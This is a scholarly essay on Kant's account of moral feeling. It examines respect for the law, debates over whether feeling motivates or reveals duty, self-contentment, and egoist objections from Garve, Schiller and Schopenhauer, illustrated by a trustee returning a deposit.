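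The case is realistic, but Ware cannot use it as evidence while treating the account as immune to contrary evidence. If confessions that elevate people count in Kant's favour, those that leave people feeling only wretched should count against him. Ware concedes that not every confession will be as elevating as Kant describes.

Kant's admission of ignorance gives him a reply to anyone who says that reason cannot produce a feeling, since that critic claims to know more about the causes of feelings than Kant thinks anyone can. But the same ignorance prevents him from showing that reason does produce respect. A sceptic could accept his whole description of respect and still say that the trustee feels it because his parents taught him to.

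The chapter goes beyond description by explaining why respect would be both painful and elevating if consciousness of the law could move us, but it does not explain how consciousness of the law can move us. Kant had used the name "philosopher's stone" for an understanding of how a judgment gets its power over the will. Ware suggests that Kant may have found the stone here after all, since he learned something a priori about our capacity to feel. But Kant says in this chapter that human reason cannot have that understanding.

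### A feeling that no one has a duty to acquire

Kant returns to moral feeling in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* on virtue. He lists it with conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself as natural predispositions that make people receptive to duty. He argues that nobody can have a duty to acquire moral feeling, because people become conscious of being bound by a duty only through this feeling. Someone who lacked it could not feel bound to acquire it. Kant adds that every human being already has it.

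In the second *Critique*, Kant denied that any feeling inclined to morality comes before the law. He now calls these predispositions "antecedent", but also says that we become conscious of them only as an effect of the law. The two accounts are consistent if we distinguish the capacity for feeling from the feelings it produces. Goy, in *Virtue and Sensibility*, explains that Kant fails to make this distinction clearly. The trustee has the capacity before he thinks about the deposit, but he has the feeling only once he recognizes that he must return it.

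Kolomý argues that the moral feeling Kant describes in 1797 is respect under its older name. Other scholars object that respect is for the law, whereas moral feeling in the later text concerns a particular action. He answers convincingly that people usually encounter the law in a particular situation, as the trustee does when he asks whether he may keep this deposit.

A second objection is that respect is always both painful and pleasant, whereas moral feeling, as Kant defines it in 1797, can be either pleasure or displeasure. Kolomý thinks Kant loosely borrowed this definition from the British sentimentalists. But Kant also gives it in the general introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, so it is unlikely to be careless. A simpler reading is that one capacity produces respect when a person faces a duty, and pleasure or displeasure when he considers whether his action agrees with that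 duty.

Kant says people have a duty to cultivate moral feeling, which they can do by admiring its inscrutable origin and by seeing how the idea of duty arouses it most strongly when nothing else is mixed in. His advice about children follows the same principle. Walsh quotes his view that adults should make a child ashamed of lying rather than punish him, because punishment would teach him to avoid lies only for fear of the consequences. According to Goy, Kant recommends in the second *Critique* that young people be given examples of good conduct from biographies, so that they pass from approval to admiration and finally to a wish to be such people themselves.

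Kant says that this training only strengthens a feeling that is already there. A sceptic will suspect that the training creates it, and watching a child learn to be ashamed of lying would not tell us which is right. The answer matters to Kant because he holds that someone with no capacity for moral feeling would be "morally dead". Such a person could not experience the law as a command, although Kant thinks that the law is valid for every rational being. Kant replies that this person would have lost their humanity and become a mere animal. He also claims that no human being is in this condition, but offers no observations to support this.

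## What respect does: accompany the will, move it or reveal the law

If a person without moral feeling could not experience the law as a command, the feeling must do something in everyone else, but Kant is unclear about what. In the second *Critique*, he calls respect "the sole and also the undoubted moral incentive", which suggests that it moves people to do their duty. But he also says that the law must determine the will immediately, and he sometimes calls the law itself the incentive. When the trustee recognizes that he owes the money, feels respect and returns it, respect may have moved him or may only have accompanied his decision. It may also have been how he knew that the law bound him.

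### Recognition without the help of feeling

Intellectualists hold that recognizing the law's authority is enough to move a person, and that the feeling is a by-product. Andrews Reath, whose 1989 article helped start the recent debate, distinguishes a practical side of respect from an affective one. In a passage Ware quotes, Reath says that the practical side motivates moral conduct and that the feeling is its effect on "certain sensible tendencies". Henry Allison defended a similar view in 1990. On this reading, the trustee returns the money because he sees that he must, and his humiliation does not motivate him.

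The best evidence for this view is Kant's insistence that the law determine the will immediately, since a law that moved people only by means of a feeling would not seem to do so. Reath can also explain why Kant writes about weights and forces, observing that this language occurs in passages that are mainly about a struggle for authority. On this reading, one defeats self-conceit more by showing that it has no claim to authority than by outweighing it.

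But Kant also says that the law "effects a feeling conducive to the influence of the law upon the will". Ware asks why Kant would say this if recognizing the law were enough to move the will. Kant's duty to strengthen moral feeling would also be odd if a stronger feeling did not affect what people do. An intellectualist can reply that the feeling clears away self-conceit and that recognition then moves the will. This fits Kant's comparison with a counterweight, but it makes the feeling an indirect part of motivation rather than a mere by-product. Ware adds that Reath considers the law's painful effects but not the elevation.

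The disagreement affects what would count as evidence against Kant. Walschots (2024), in *Incentives of the Mind*, cites three authors who argued in 2010 that neuroscience poses a problem for Kant, because cognitive states do not seem to control moral behaviour independently of desire. This is an objection to Kant only if he thought that cognitive states did control moral behaviour in this way. On the intellectualist reading, reason produces moral pleasure, but the pleasure does not help to explain why anyone acts morally.

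### Respect as a force

Affectivists hold that the feeling of respect helps to move people to act. Richard McCarty, who named the view in 1993, accepts that moral motivation begins with recognition of the law, but holds that it also depends on the feeling that follows, which can be stronger or weaker. On his view, the trustee's wish for the money and his respect pull him in opposite directions. If he keeps the money while knowing that he should return it, his respect was too weak. Walschots reports that most scholars now favour some form of affectivism. He counts Allison's 1990 book as intellectualist but Allison's 2011 commentary on the *Groundwork* as affectivist.

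Affectivism explains weakness of will easily, but it is harder to reconcile with Kant's view of freedom. If the stronger feeling always wins, the trustee seems to have no choice. Kant says in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that no incentive can determine a free choice unless the person has incorporated it into his maxim. The trustee must make it his principle to act on respect, or on greed, before either can lead him to act. Patrick Frierson argues that a contest of forces is compatible with free choice. As Walschots explains, Frierson thinks that empirical psychology treats the feeling as a cause that necessitates what follows, although people deciding what to do must regard themselves as free.

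Sargentis (2012), in *Moral Motivation in Kant*, concludes from affectivism that Kant is an externalist about motivation, meaning that he thinks something other than moral judgment must supply the motive. On Sargentis's reading, knowing one's duty produces the feeling of respect, and only the feeling moves the person. Most commentators call Kant an internalist, meaning that he thinks a moral judgment moves a person by itself.

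The conclusion depends partly on what "external" means. Respect is a different state from the judgment, but Kant thinks a finite rational being is never aware of the law without feeling respect, so no such being could sincerely make the judgment and have no motive. Kant's affectivist position also differs from that of Hutcheson, who thinks a truth moves people only by engaging an affection they already have. Kant thinks reason itself produces the feeling that moves people, so he can be an affectivist and still be a rationalist about motivation.

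### Whether the feeling comes too late

Ware thinks both camps leave unanswered a doubt he calls motivational effect scepticism. Unlike Hume, Ware's sceptic grants that reason produces feelings, but asks whether any of them is the right kind to explain why someone acts from duty.

If respect is only the discomfort of giving up something one wanted, it comes too late to be an incentive. A driver who slows down for a police officer, for example, is moved by his wish to avoid a fine, and his discomfort at holding back comes afterward. A pleasant feeling would face the same difficulty unless it were more closely connected with recognizing the law.

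Ware looks for this connection from the agent's own point of view. He argues that the trustee's humiliation and elevation have the same object, the trustee's freedom. The trustee misused that freedom when he gave his wishes the authority of a law, and he can also use it to take that authority away. His own happiness, which had seemed very important while he deliberated, now seems minor. Ware concludes that the resulting self-respect is suited to move the trustee, because it comes from awareness of his autonomy and not from an inclination.

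Ware agrees with the affectivists that recognition is not enough. But he objects that McCarty describes the feeling only from outside, as a force of a certain strength, and so cannot say what it is like to act on it.

Ware shows that self-respect concerns the right thing, but not that it comes early enough to influence the decision. Affectivists have a simpler answer. The driver feels discomfort after he has decided, whereas the trustee feels respect after judging that he ought to return the money but before deciding whether to do it, so the feeling can influence his decision. It would come too late only if his judgment had already settled what he would do.

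Ware follows Kant in saying that self-respect motivates the trustee by giving him an interest in making the law his highest maxim. This claim also needs further argument, because being aware of a power does not give anyone a reason to use it. A man may be pleased to find that he is strong enough to swim across a river, yet stay on the bank. Similarly, the trustee might enjoy discovering that he can resist his greed, yet still keep the money.

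### An impelling cause of desire

Baumgarten called incentives "impelling causes", meaning that they encourage an effect without necessitating it. Walschots argues that Kant kept this idea but gave the role to feelings, whereas Baumgarten had given it to perceptions of the good. For example, a man sees someone drinking coffee, remembers how much he enjoys it, and desires a cup. His perception leads to a feeling, and the feeling to a desire. Similarly, when the trustee thinks of his duty, his awareness of the law produces respect, and respect impels him to desire to return the money.

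Kant means more by "desire" than we usually do. According to a student's notes from the late 1770s, he said that desiring consists in acting, and that a desire one does nothing about is a mere wish. If the trustee desires, in this sense, to return the money, he is already acting on the desire. Some affectivists treat respect as a desire. Walschots objects that Kant regards feeling and desire as separate powers of the mind, and that a person can feel respect without acting.

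His argument about freedom has four steps.

1. Everyone who forms maxims becomes aware of the moral law.
2. Awareness of the law necessarily produces respect.
3. If respect necessarily produced the desire to obey, everyone would do their duty.
4. People often do not do their duty, although Kant thinks that even a hardened scoundrel is aware of the law. Free choice must therefore come between the feeling and the desire.

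This also explains why Kant calls both the law and respect incentives. The law is the objective ground of the action, a reason that every rational being can share. Respect is the subjective ground, which produces the desire in a particular person.

Walschots admits that Kant never says explicitly that respect is an impelling cause. Much of Walschots's evidence comes from lecture notes, where it can be hard to tell Kant's own views from Baumgarten's. But Kant writes in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that impulses can affect human choice without determining it, which fits Walschots's proposal well.

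It is less clear what respect then explains. Baumgarten could say that the trustee returns the money because the considerations for doing so outweigh those against it. Kant cannot say this if choice is free in the way Walschots supposes. Both respect and greed impel the trustee, and he could follow either, so respect does not explain why he acts on it when another man does not. Walschots can reply that the trustee chose to, and Kant thinks nobody can explain how a free will is possible. Respect then gives the trustee an incentive to do his duty but does not explain his choice.

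In *Jenseits von Affektivismus und Intellektualismus* ("Beyond Affectivism and Intellectualism"), Noller argues that both readings are true, because respect is a structure of the will with a rational and an emotional dimension. Few affectivists would deny that respect has both dimensions, but they disagree with intellectualists about whether the trustee would still act if his respect had only the rational one.

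### Pleasure as the will's own activity

All these readings treat the feeling as an effect of the law. Kant appears to reject this in section 12 of the *Critique of Judgement*. While discussing beauty, he says that we cannot know a priori that an idea will cause pleasure or displeasure, because only experience teaches us what causes what. This seems to conflict with his earlier claim to have derived respect a priori. He replies that, strictly, he derived only the determination of the will from the idea of morality. The state of mind of a will determined by something "is at once in itself a feeling of pleasure and identical with it", so the pleasure is not a further effect.

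This would remove the conflict between knowing a priori that we feel respect and not knowing a priori what causes what. But in Meredith's translation, Kant speaks of the will being determined "by any means", not only by the moral law. So a man who resolves to keep the deposit for himself is also in a state of pleasure. If moral pleasure is special, it must be because of what determines the will.

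Elizondo uses this passage to argue that some pleasures belong to reason itself. He begins with section 10, where Kant defines pleasure as the consciousness that an idea tends to keep one in one's present state. Someone who sips a good wine savours the taste and wants it to continue. Someone who sees a beautiful flower stops and keeps looking. Elizondo thinks the wine drinker is passive, even though the taste holds his attention, whereas the pleasure in the flower comes from the viewer's own imagination and understanding at play.

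Elizondo then applies this to the will.

1. Pleasure is consciousness of a state that tends to maintain itself.
2. If the state is a person's own rational activity, the pleasure is rational as well, and is not an effect on the senses.
3. Kant says that no force in nature departs from its own laws unless something interferes. A moving body, for example, continues in a straight line until something deflects it. The same is true of the mind's powers.
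4. The will's own law is the moral law. Willing well is therefore what the will does unless something interferes, as when inclinations lead a person to misrepresent what is good.
5. Willing well is conscious, self-directed and self-maintaining, so it is pleasant in itself.

He compares two scientists, Alex and Betty, who are each trying to find the relation between two compounds. Alex only wants to satisfy his supervisor and is miserable until he has the answer. Betty thinks the research is worth doing and enjoys it even when it is hard. Both are pleased when they succeed. A trustee who returns the money because it is right is like Betty, so he can feel pleasure before the heirs have been paid.

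The comparison makes the idea plausible, but does not show that the pleasure belongs to reason. Betty may just be fond of research, and then her enjoyment would depend on an inclination. Step 3 is also doubtful. If the proper working of every mental power maintained itself, ordinary knowledge should be pleasant too. But Kant says we feel no pleasure at all in applying the basic concepts of the understanding. Elizondo acknowledges this problem and suggests that Kant should perhaps have been less reluctant to find pleasure there.

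Elizondo also considers a mother who is miserable about turning in her wayward son but does it because it is right. He says she is also pleased, because people can have conflicting feelings. They can, but if she reports only misery, the theory seems to be the only reason to think she feels any pleasure. His account works better for small kindnesses, such as telling a stranger she has dropped her scarf, since people often feel good while doing them.

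Elizondo offers this view as an option for Kant's followers, without claiming that it was Kant's settled view. He thinks that the painful and elevating feelings of the second *Critique* exist alongside rational pleasure. Only a being with inclinations can feel respect, but a purely rational being could take pleasure in willing well. Kant says in his lectures on religion that God feels pleasure, which would be impossible if all pleasure came from the senses.

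In *Kant on Moral Respect* (2021), Berg argues that respect is identical with the conscious determination of the will by the law, and is neither a by-product of that determination nor the cause of an action. Pinzan, in *The Feeling of Respect and Morality for the Finite Rational Being* (online June 2025), objects that in the *Groundwork* Kant goes on to call respect the effect of the law on the person. He also cites Kant's statements that respect is not a judgment about an object and does not serve to appraise actions. These statements count more against Janelle DeWitt's view that respect is a value judgment that initiates action. Berg can accept them, because a person may appraise an action before the law determines his will. She can also answer the objection from the *Groundwork* by saying that the will's determination is itself the effect Kant meant.

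People who feel respect and disobey the law anyway are a harder problem for Berg. The nobleman who admires the trustee's honesty feels respect, but he may still leave his own debts unpaid. If feeling respect just were having one's will determined to act by the law, he would pay them. Berg's view can still hold if "determination" means only that the nobleman recognizes he is bound by the law. But then respect does not explain why one man who feels it obeys and another does not, and Kant again needs a free choice that comes between the feeling and the action.

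If the pleasure is identical with willing the law, it cannot come after the willing, but it cannot cause it either. The trustee's pleasure is then more closely grounded in reason than on any other reading, because it is the activity of his reason as he experiences it. Morality could not start from such a pleasure, since he could feel it only while willing the law.

### Knowing the law through feeling

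Feeling might still have a more basic role if people needed it to know that the law binds them. Dieter Schönecker defends this view in *Das gefühlte Faktum der Vernunft* ("The Felt Fact of Reason", 2013). He states it as three theses in *Why there is no fact of reason in the Groundwork*: (1) Kant's doctrine that consciousness of the law is a fact of reason is meant to justify our belief that the law binds us; (2) we recognize the categorical imperative immediately in that consciousness; and (3) we become aware of its unconditional validity in the feeling of respect. To defend Kant, Schönecker draws on Reformed epistemology, a movement in the philosophy of religion whose members hold that belief in God can be reasonable without an argument for it.

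Some of Kant's later remarks support Schönecker. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that all consciousness of obligation depends on moral feeling. He also says nobody could even think of a duty without feeling respect for the law within himself. If the trustee must feel respect before he can think of returning the money as a duty, respect is more than the result of knowing his duty.

Jeanine Grenberg also argues that we have access to the moral law through respect. According to Nourbakhshi, in *The Fact of Reason*, Ware objects that Grenberg assumes any fact that forces itself on us must reach us through sensibility. The objection is a good one. Kant says that the law forces itself on us, but so does the conclusion of a geometric proof, and that does not mean we reach the conclusion through feeling.

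Bojanowski replies to Schönecker in *Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist* (2017). He agrees that respect makes us feel the law's obligatory character, but denies that this feeling is how we know the law is valid. On his view, we know this through reason and then feel how that knowledge limits and humiliates us. His reading fits Kant's account of humiliation better, because the trustee is humbled by comparing himself with what the law requires, and he could not do this unless he already knew that the law had authority over him. Kant also objected to moral-sense theorists that people must recognize a duty before they can feel satisfied at having done it. If Schönecker is right, those theorists can ask why the same objection does not apply to Kant.

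Schönecker has an answer if the feeling and the recognition occur together. He would then avoid the view of Kant's opponents that the trustee infers his duty from a feeling he already has. But occurring together does not show whether the feeling depends on the recognition or the recognition on the feeling. The passages from the *Metaphysics of Morals* are also weaker evidence than they look. They show that a person without moral feeling could not be conscious of an obligation. But a condition of knowing something need not justify the belief, just as a person must be awake to follow a proof, though being awake does not support its conclusion.

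Pinzan takes a position between the two. Building on a distinction of Kleingeld's, he says that the fact of reason makes us aware of a fundamental law of practical reason, but not yet of its authority over our inclinations. As finite beings, we also regard our inclinations as good reasons to act. Through respect, we see that the law conflicts with our desires when we give them priority, and that it agrees with our nature as rational beings. Pinzan argues that we don't fully understand what a duty is until we feel respect. The trustee might know that he could not will his maxim as a universal law but still wonder why this should matter more than his family's needs. He understands that it does when he feels respect.

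This realistically describes how a rule one has merely understood can come to seem binding. But it is hard to separate the law from its authority as Pinzan does. He quotes Kant as saying that under the law we ought "absolutely" to act in a certain way, and a trustee who understands this already knows that the law overrides his other reasons, however little he feels it. Pinzan can say that such a trustee does not *fully* recognize the law's authority, but then respect deepens knowledge he already has through reason.

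If Schönecker is right, feeling is part of the foundation of our moral knowledge, but not of the law itself. The law could be valid because of reason even if we knew of its validity only through respect. Kant would still differ from Hutcheson, for whom right and wrong depend on what the moral sense approves.

But on Schönecker's reading, Kant would lose an advantage over Hutcheson when someone asks for a justification. Suppose the trustee asks how he knows that the law binds him. Kant must answer that the trustee becomes aware of this in feeling respect. But a man raised to believe that honour requires him to fight duels may feel just as strongly bound. The universal-law test could show that his maxim is wrong, but he would still need to know that the test has authority over him. If he can know this only by another feeling, he cannot use the test to show that this feeling comes from reason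 and not from his upbringing. Kant avoids this difficulty on Bojanowski's reading, but he must still explain how reason knows that the law is valid without deriving it from anything else.

Schönecker's reading also makes it hard to see how a being without feelings could know that the law binds it, a conclusion he extends to machines. Kant denies that God feels respect but does not think God is ignorant of the moral law. Schönecker can limit his claim to finite beings, for whom the law is a command. He would then have to explain why reason needs feeling to know the law in finite beings but not in God.

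## Whether people do their duty for the pleasure it brings

The trustee is also glad after he acts, whatever role respect played beforehand. A psychological egoist, who thinks people ultimately want only their own good, can use this gladness to explain the whole action. The trustee knew he would be pleased with himself if he returned the money and miserable if he kept it, so he returned it to get the better feeling. The egoist can accept that honest people feel the satisfaction they describe, and the greater that satisfaction is, the more plausible his explanation looks.

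### Hutcheson and Butler on egoism

Hutcheson was particularly vulnerable to this challenge because he thought the moral sense gives people more pleasure and pain than all their other faculties. His main reply, as Walschots reconstructs it, is that nobody can produce an affection in himself by deciding to have it. A bribe may get us to try to ruin a man, but "it can never make us hate him". Similarly, the prospect of pleasure may get us to help him but cannot make us care about him, and the moral sense approves only of people who care. Hutcheson adds that benevolence is sometimes painful, as when we help someone in distress, so a person seeking pleasure might prefer not to be benevolent.

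He also concedes that the prospect of an advantage can turn our attention to the qualities in other people that naturally arouse affection, and that the affection will follow if we find them. Someone who wanted the pleasure of being benevolent could therefore seek out kind people and wait for his own good will to arise. Walschots thinks this concedes too much to the egoist, because a moderate egoist can accept benevolence that self-interest has brought about. But the concession is about how an affection begins, not what it aims at. A man who joins a club to meet customers may make a friend there and later nurse him through an illness with no thought of business. If he wants his friend to recover for the friend's own sake, egoism is false of him, even though he joined the club out of self-interest.

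Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave a different reply in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that pleasure comes from getting something we already want, so a person who wanted only pleasure would have little to get it from. Hunger is a desire for food, not for the pleasure of eating, and without it a meal would give much less pleasure. In the same way, the trustee could take no pleasure in returning the money unless he already cared about something other than pleasure, such as honesty or the heirs' claim.

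Butler overstates his case, since some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of lilac, need no earlier desire. His argument also doesn't explain why the trustee wants to be honest. Perhaps the trustee's parents praised him as a child for giving back a toy, he enjoyed the praise, and he has wanted to be honest ever since because honesty has been pleasant. Butler refutes an egoist who says that people want only pleasure, but not one who says that pleasure is the only thing they want for its own sake.

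### Self-contentment

In the second *Critique*, Kant uses the term self-contentment (*Selbstzufriedenheit*) for the satisfaction that must accompany consciousness of virtue. Unlike happiness, this satisfaction is not enjoyment. Kant calls it a "negative satisfaction" with one's existence, in which a person is conscious of needing nothing.

The contentment of someone who acts from duty is negative because it consists in relief from inclinations. Kant says that inclinations change, grow when we indulge them, and leave a greater void than the one we meant to fill. A man who wants to increase his fortune may find that each gain makes the next one seem necessary. Kant concludes that inclinations are always a burden to a rational being, even the good ones. Sympathy, for example, annoys right-thinking people when they feel it before they have considered their duty. Someone who acts from duty still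 feels his inclinations, but they do not decide what he does, and to that extent he escapes the discontent they bring. His contentment resembles the bliss of God, who has no needs, but falls short of it because no human being can be entirely free of needs.

Kant's view of desire is too bleak. A person who likes a walk after dinner can take one and be satisfied, without wanting a longer one each time. If many inclinations are this harmless, relief from them explains less of the trustee's contentment than Kant supposes.

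Kant also explains why people mistake contentment for their motive. When reason determines the will directly, it moves us to act just as the expectation of pleasure would. We therefore easily mistake something we do for something we merely feel, and suppose that a feeling moved us. Kant compares this to an optical illusion and says that even the most experienced people cannot entirely avoid it. An egoist can reply that if people cannot reliably tell by introspection whether reason or a feeling moved them, a trustee who is sure he acted from duty may himself be under an illusion.

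Self-contentment differs from happiness, which is contentment with one's condition and depends partly on luck. Walschots notes that the German word for happiness, *Glückseligkeit*, contains the word for luck. The trustee of the 1793 essay may be content with himself although nearly everything about his condition makes him miserable. Self-contentment also differs from respect. Even people who go on to break the law feel respect for it, but only someone who has done his duty can be content with himself for doing it. The nobleman who respects the trustee's honesty has no such contentment while he leaves his own creditors waiting.

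A clear conscience is more similar to self-contentment, and Kant does not always distinguish the two. Kolomý (2025), in *Virtue Is Its Own Reward*, separates them by what they relieve: a clear conscience relieves the fear of having done wrong, whereas self-contentment relieves the sense of being at the mercy of one's needs. A trustee who never wanted the money can have a clear conscience about it, but he has not had to master any desire for it.

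Sweet merit, unlike these two, is a positive pleasure. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that people earn it by making others happy and enjoy it through sympathy. If the people they help are ungrateful, the merit is bitter and produces only contentment with oneself, though Kant thinks the merit is then greater. A trustee who merely pays what he owes earns no merit, because the heirs have a right to the money. But Kant finds merit in someone who makes respect for other people's rights his principle, since nobody can demand that of him.

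### Who can feel it

Commentators disagree about whether a single dutiful act is enough for self-contentment. Walschots thinks it is not, citing Kant's remark that a person must be at least half way to being honest before he can even imagine such a feeling. In Walschots's view, this makes Kant's theory less vulnerable to the egoist than Hutcheson's. An entirely selfish man would get the pleasure of Hutcheson's moral sense from one benevolent act, but nobody can count on self-contentment after doing his duty once.

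Kolomý agrees that Kant reserves self-contentment for the virtuous, but rejects Walschots's reasons. He takes the remark about the half-honest man to concern the ability to hear one's own conscience. He also thinks that Kant could rule out doing one's duty for the sake of contentment without reserving contentment for the virtuous, because anyone who acted for contentment would turn it into one more inclination and lose the independence from inclinations that produces it. Kolomý instead bases the restriction on Kant's statement that contentment comes from "consciousness of mastery over one's inclinations". Mastery is a lasting strength, which Kant calls virtue. This is plausible, because a single success, such as a drinker's refusal of one glass, is weak evidence of mastery.

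Elizondo (2016), in *Morality is its own Reward*, doubts that relief from inclinations can be the right kind of satisfaction. Kant calls self-contentment intellectual, but being free of troublesome desires is a state of a person's sensible nature, however he reached it. He could even have reached it by satisfying those desires. Kant also attributes the highest degree of self-contentment to God, who has no inclinations to master.

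Elizondo therefore suggests that Kant's followers adopt a positive account. He says that being content is being motivated to remain in one's present condition. This seems incompatible with acting, because people usually act to change something and stop once it has changed. But a person of good will also acts because the action is good in itself. Elizondo imagines a traveller helping a fellow passenger put his suitcase in the overhead bin. She wants to do what is good, not to prolong the lifting, and once the suitcase is in place, that means sitting down and clearing the aisle. Her good willing continues after each action ends, and she is content in it. On this view, self-contentment and happiness are separate parts of human well-being, and nothing in the account requires years of practice.

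Elizondo's objection to the negative account is strong, but his own account counts people as content too easily. The trustee who hands over the money while his children go hungry wants to act as he does, so he is content on this account, even though he might be insulted to be described that way.

*Do good people love themselves?* finds a positive account of contentment in a footnote to Kant's later *Religion*, which distinguishes wishing oneself well from taking delight in oneself. Kant allows a rational form of this delight, but only for a person who subordinates all his maxims to the moral law. The paper argues that this delight is a real feeling of self-love, and that it strengthens virtue because people who have it no longer need to flatter themselves. Such a feeling explains better than a merely negative satisfaction why contentment should matter to anyone. It also gives the egoist a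 more attractive pleasure to offer as the real motive for doing one's duty.

### Garve's objection and the circle

Christian Garve raised the egoist's objection against Kant in 1792. He could not find in his heart the distinction between wanting to be happy and wanting to deserve happiness, and he found it inconceivable that anyone could become aware of having done his duty entirely disinterestedly. Kant replied in the 1793 essay, in a 1796 essay on the superior tone some philosophers had adopted, and in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. In the two later works he calls his opponent a "eudaimonist", and Walschots has no doubt that he means Garve. The eudaimonist says that an upright man's real motive is the contentment he expects to feel when he looks back on his conduct.

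Kant replies that this reasoning is circular.

1. The upright man can expect contentment only from the consciousness of having done his duty.
2. He must therefore first regard himself as bound to do it, and do it without asking what he will get in return.
3. The eudaimonist says that he does it only because he expects the contentment.
4. The contentment would then have to be both the cause of his doing his duty and the effect.

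The eudaimonist can readily answer that the man expects the contentment before he acts and feels it afterwards, just as a labourer expects his wages before he works and receives them when he has finished. Working for wages is not circular. Kant's argument therefore depends on its second step, that a person can feel this contentment only if he did not do his duty in order to get it.

So understood, the argument succeeds against anyone who knowingly does his duty only for the contentment. If the trustee knew that he had returned the money just to feel pleased with himself, he could hardly be pleased with his honesty. But the argument does not show that anyone ever acts from duty, because contentment depends on what a person believes about his motive. Since people cannot be certain of their motives, Walschots takes self-contentment to arise from the belief that one has acted from duty, which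 may be false. Kant observes that a man who is too weak to risk a crime often regards his weakness as virtue. Likewise, a trustee who was moved by the hope of contentment without realizing it could believe that he had acted from duty, and so feel content.

Kolomý replies that Kant denies only certainty about our motives, not all knowledge of them. When duty and inclination conflict and a person does his duty, he very likely acted from duty. This is a good reply to someone who suspects the trustee of greed or laziness, but it is less effective against Garve, because a person's wish to be content with himself always inclines him to do what he takes to be his duty.

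Walschots concludes that, for Kant, the moral motive cannot reduce to self-interest. This is true largely because of what Kant means by a moral motive, but Garve doubts that anyone has such a motive. The charge of circularity addresses this doubt less directly than Kant's concession that perhaps nobody has ever acted purely from duty, although everyone knows that he ought to.

The egoist has not proved his own claim either. People foresee many effects of their actions that they do not aim at, including pleasant ones. A surgeon may know that she will enjoy her patient's thanks but still operate to save his life. Even if experiments show that helping others makes people happier, it does not follow that they help in order to be happier.

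### Cultivating virtue for the sake of contentment

If contentment comes only after long practice, as Walschots says, a patient egoist can plan for it. Suppose a young man notices that honest people seem at peace with themselves and decides to become one of them. He begins by paying small debts promptly, each time imagining how content he will be at sixty, but over the years he stops thinking about this. When someone entrusts a deposit to him, he returns it because it isn't his. He has then acted from duty, and he has the contentment he originally wanted.

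Kant might doubt that the plan could get started. He says Epicurus mistakenly presupposed virtue in the people he wanted to make virtuous. Kant argues that praising the peace of mind that comes from integrity cannot make a man virtuous if integrity is something "for which he has no sense." But the young man can take other people's word that integrity brings peace of mind, as children take up the violin before they can enjoy playing it. Walschots thinks Kant would even regard good conduct from self-interest as a necessary stage of moral education.

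In the *Religion*, however, Kant says that becoming good also requires a change of heart, in which a person makes the law his highest principle. The young man cannot do this for the sake of contentment. If he would stop being honest once it no longer contented him, he has acquired a useful habit but has not changed his principle. Whatever his reason for starting, whether he acts from duty depends on whether he would now stay honest without the contentment.

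The plan resembles the one Hutcheson conceded was possible. It shows that people can get contentment by aiming at it indirectly, which Kant's charge of circularity seemed to rule out. But the plan works only if the young man eventually cares about honesty for its own sake, and egoists deny that anyone does.

### Schiller's complaint

The poet Friedrich Schiller is famous for the opposite complaint, that Kant leaves no room for pleasure in doing one's duty. In one verse, a man who enjoys helping his friends worries that he is not virtuous. He is told to despise them and then do with aversion what duty commands. Scholars disagree about whether Schiller was attacking Kant or making fun of Kant's critics. The verse would fail as an attack, because Kant objects to pleasure only as the reason for doing one's duty.

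Schiller made a more serious criticism in his essay *On Grace and Dignity* (1793). According to Winegar's *An Unfamiliar and Positive Law*, Schiller knew that Kant allowed people to enjoy doing their duty, and he agreed that the moral law comes from reason. He objected that Kant requires even people with the noblest feelings to act from strict respect for the law, so that a law they give themselves feels like somebody else's command. Schiller's ideal is the "beautiful soul", whose moral sense has shaped her feelings so thoroughly that she can safely follow them.

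He gives an example in a letter of the same year. A traveller finds a wounded man on the road, puts down his own load and offers to carry him to the next village. When the man asks what will happen to the load, the traveller answers that he does not know and hardly cares. He knows only that the man needs help and that he is obliged to give it. The traveller acts because it is his duty, yet shows no sign of a struggle.

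Kant replied in a footnote added to the second edition of the *Religion*. He admits that he cannot associate grace with duty, because duty commands unconditionally. Like the law Moses received on Sinai, it fills us with awe. But here the lawgiver is in us, so we also feel the sublimity of our own vocation, which "enraptures us more than any beauty". Kant ends the note by saying that a cheerful heart is a sign of genuine virtue, and that a person who does his duty in dejection secretly hates the law.

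Several recent commentators, including Paul Guyer, Frederick Beiser and Anne Margaret Baxley, have emphasized Kant's remarks about joy. Winegar argues that sublimity matters more, because nobody can enjoy obeying a law that he experiences as tyranny. A person can feel the sublimity of the law just by considering that it comes from his own reason, even if he has failed to keep it. He then has no need to hate the law and can learn to take pleasure in following it. Schiller relies on an inclination to duty to stop the law from feeling tyrannical, so he has to explain how people who still feel tyrannized could acquire that inclination.

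Winegar's reading follows the order of the footnote and explains how moral improvement could begin. It is less clear that people react as Kant says, since a debtor who thinks about the law he has just broken may feel accused without feeling exalted.

Kant also told his students that nobody can be attracted to duty as such, because duty demands sacrifices. This is hard to reconcile with his later view that an interest in honesty can grow into a "sense-free" inclination, which sounds much like Schiller's inclination to duty. In *The End of All Things* (1794), he even says that when people do not do something gladly, they do so little of it that respect without love is an unreliable incentive.

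Schiller accepts that grace is not always possible. When duty requires a terrible sacrifice, even a beautiful soul has to restrain her feelings, and she shows dignity instead. He would presumably expect dignity from the trustee whose family is in need. He and Kant disagree mainly about easier cases, where Schiller would let an honest person act from her love of honesty, while Kant still wants her to act from respect.

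### Schopenhauer and the highest good

Kant holds that morality directs us towards the highest good, in which people are happy in proportion to their virtue. The laws of nature do not connect virtue with happiness, so he thinks we have to assume a God who can connect them. Arthur Schopenhauer, a German philosopher of the next generation, objected that this reintroduces happiness as a reward for virtue. In a passage that Walschots quotes, he says that happiness is supposedly not the motive for virtue in Kant's theory, yet is present "like a secret article" that makes the rest of the contract a sham.

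Kant had already answered a similar objection from Garve in the 1793 essay. He argued that the highest good includes happiness only in proportion to desert. A person who wills it therefore wills his own happiness only as far as he deserves it, and he may deserve little. In the first preface to *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone*, Kant says that people need no incentive other than the law to do their duty, and that if someone does need another, it is his own fault.

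Walschots adds that this happiness is too uncertain to be much of an incentive. He says the same of sweet merit, because we cannot work out what would make other people happy. Neither point is convincing, because people buy lottery tickets even though the reward is uncertain, and someone who cooks dinner for friends can usually predict that they will enjoy it. Kant himself thought that if we knew for certain that God would reward us, we would act only from self-interest, so it would be strange if a probable reward did not tempt us at all.

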